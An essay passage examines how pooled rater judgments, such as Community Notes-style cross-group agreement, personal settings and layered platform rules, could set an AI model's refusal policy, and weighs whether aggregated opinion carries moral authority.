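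After a first round of scoring, the algorithm drops raters whose early ratings matched fewer than 66% of the provisional results, along with contributors who wrote poorly rated notes. In the data that Wojcik and colleagues used, these filters removed about half the raters. They may remove people who consistently disagree with the outcome as well as careless ones. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) also criticize the model for giving the remaining raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology.

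In a survey experiment, people who saw a note chosen by the method were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. Wojcik and colleagues used this survey to select their algorithm, which may have exaggerated its advantage. In a later survey with a lower bar for including notes, the reduction was 26%.

### Cross-group agreement as a rule for harm labels

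Meta has a similar system. According to *Facebook Community Notes*, it publishes a note when contributors who normally disagree find it helpful, and it uses their rating histories to identify who normally disagrees. A developer could likewise require agreement across groups before a model refuses a prompt, so that no single faction could decide what everyone may read. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) similarly argues for cross-group agreement on social media. Such agreement gives discretion to users collectively, which eases the worry that regulation will serve private or government interests.

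A note, however, adds information to a post, while a refusal withholds it. If groups disagree about a note, the platform can leave the post as it was, but a model must still respond in some way. The developer's choice of default decides the contested cases, as it does under the all-flag and any-flag rules, and each group can block a departure from that default.

The meaning of "viewpoint" is also unclear for harm labels. The algorithm finds the main pattern of disagreement among raters, whatever causes it. Goyal and colleagues interpret the pattern on X as ideology, but among harm raters it could be expertise. If chemists regularly flag requests for precursors that other raters don't flag, the algorithm could treat being a chemist as a viewpoint and discount the only informed judgments.

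Organized groups may also be able to block a result. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes a note that refuted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and was rated helpful within about three hours. The original poster then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and it lost its helpful status after about a day, although the timing doesn't prove that the campaign caused the change. The journalists found at least twenty other such attempts by two channels.

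Waiting for agreement also takes time. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) supports the criticism that notes appear too slowly, and says X announced a pilot of a new scoring method in November 2025. A model has to respond within seconds, so a developer would need to collect ratings beforehand and train a classifier to predict agreement on new prompts.

Cross-group agreement seems to work best for questions where either outcome is tolerable and people differ mainly in their values, such as how a model should discuss a disputed political issue. It is a poor test for requests that could lead to serious physical harm, because a group that doesn't understand the danger can block a refusal.

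### More than one policy

A developer can avoid some of these conflicts by using more than one policy. OpenAI expects that no single set of behaviors will suit everyone, and says that future work could define several defaults that reflect different values.

Suppose 55% of users want an assistant that writes explicit fiction and 45% want one that refuses. Any single policy gives at least 45% of users an assistant they don't want, while a personal setting lets each user choose. The impossibility theorems don't apply to such a setting, because no rule has to combine the users' judgments into one result.

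Policies for whole countries or groups achieve less. If a country splits 60–40, a national policy still overrules 40% of its people, and the developer needs an aggregation rule for each country. Separate reward models for different groups have the same problem and need more data. If ten groups each need as many labels as a single model would, the developer must collect ten times as many.

A model can also present several views in one answer. The public constitution encourages this with a principle that favors "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation". This approach works well when people disagree about what is true or right, but it can't settle whether to reveal dangerous information, such as a lethal dose, because an answer must either include the information or omit it.

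Personal settings also fail when an answer can harm other people. If 99.9% of 100 million users chose to block instructions for making a weapon, 100,000 people could still get them and pass them on. A refusal protects third parties only if every user chooses it, so personal settings in effect apply the all-flag rule to the whole population. The same problem arises between countries if people in a strict country can get the information from someone in a lenient one.

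Developers therefore tend to combine shared limits with settings that can vary. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, summarizes a version of the Model Spec in which platform rules come first, followed by the application developer's instructions and then the user's. That version always prohibits sexual content involving minors but allows erotica and gore in some contexts. The ranking works like the fixed priority order described earlier, since each level decides only what the levels above it leave open. Someone must still decide which questions belong to which level, and that decision applies to everyone. People may contest it because they also have preferences about what other people's assistants do, as in Sen's paradox.

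Limits can also vary by operator. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* reports that Anthropic's constitution did not govern military deployments of Claude. The company instead relied on contracts that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance of Americans. Only two parties agree to such a contract, and many of the people it affects have no say in it.

### Whether pooled opinion has moral authority

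Even with a perfect aggregation rule, agreement among 80% of raters that a request is harmful wouldn't show that the model should refuse it. The raters may be misinformed or prejudiced. A majority might, for example, want a model to refuse sympathetic questions about an unpopular religion.

Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, adds that designers must decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. They can't justify these choices by appealing to society's aggregate values, because the choices determine what those values are.

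The researchers made all three choices for the public constitution. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, used statements and votes to measure values, and combined the votes by group-aware consensus. Different choices could have produced different principles from the same public.

Baum worries mainly that someone could manipulate such choices, for instance by asking loaded questions or giving a say only to allies. In an extreme case, an actor could kill everyone who disagrees, and a system that follows the values of the living would then adopt the killer's. Some influence on people's values, such as education, is legitimate, so designers need a standard for telling good influence from bad. Baum argues that this standard can't come from the aggregate either, and that designers could instead choose an ethical framework that doesn't depend on aggregation.

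One reply is that aggregation doesn't have to discover moral truth. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair. People who disagree about the principles may still accept the result of a process that gave nobody an arbitrary advantage.

A fair process can justify a policy that no rater would have chosen. Suppose three raters judge three unrelated prompts, and each wants the model to refuse a different one. Under majority voting, the model answers all three, which none of them proposed. Each rater agrees with this policy on two of the three prompts. If the developer adopted one rater's policy instead, the other two would each agree with it on only one prompt. The raters have good reason to accept the majority's policy, because it treats them equally and is closer to their views overall than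 any of their own proposals.

This reply is strongest when the participants are the people who must live with the result. The public constitution reflects the votes of US adults, but models trained this way could serve people around the world. OpenAI acknowledges that its process may lack legitimacy because people find the automated steps hard to interpret. Someone injured by a weapon that a model helped to build has little reason to accept the policy just because the vote was fair. A developer therefore needs to justify its most serious limits with reasons that don't depend on how a panel voted.
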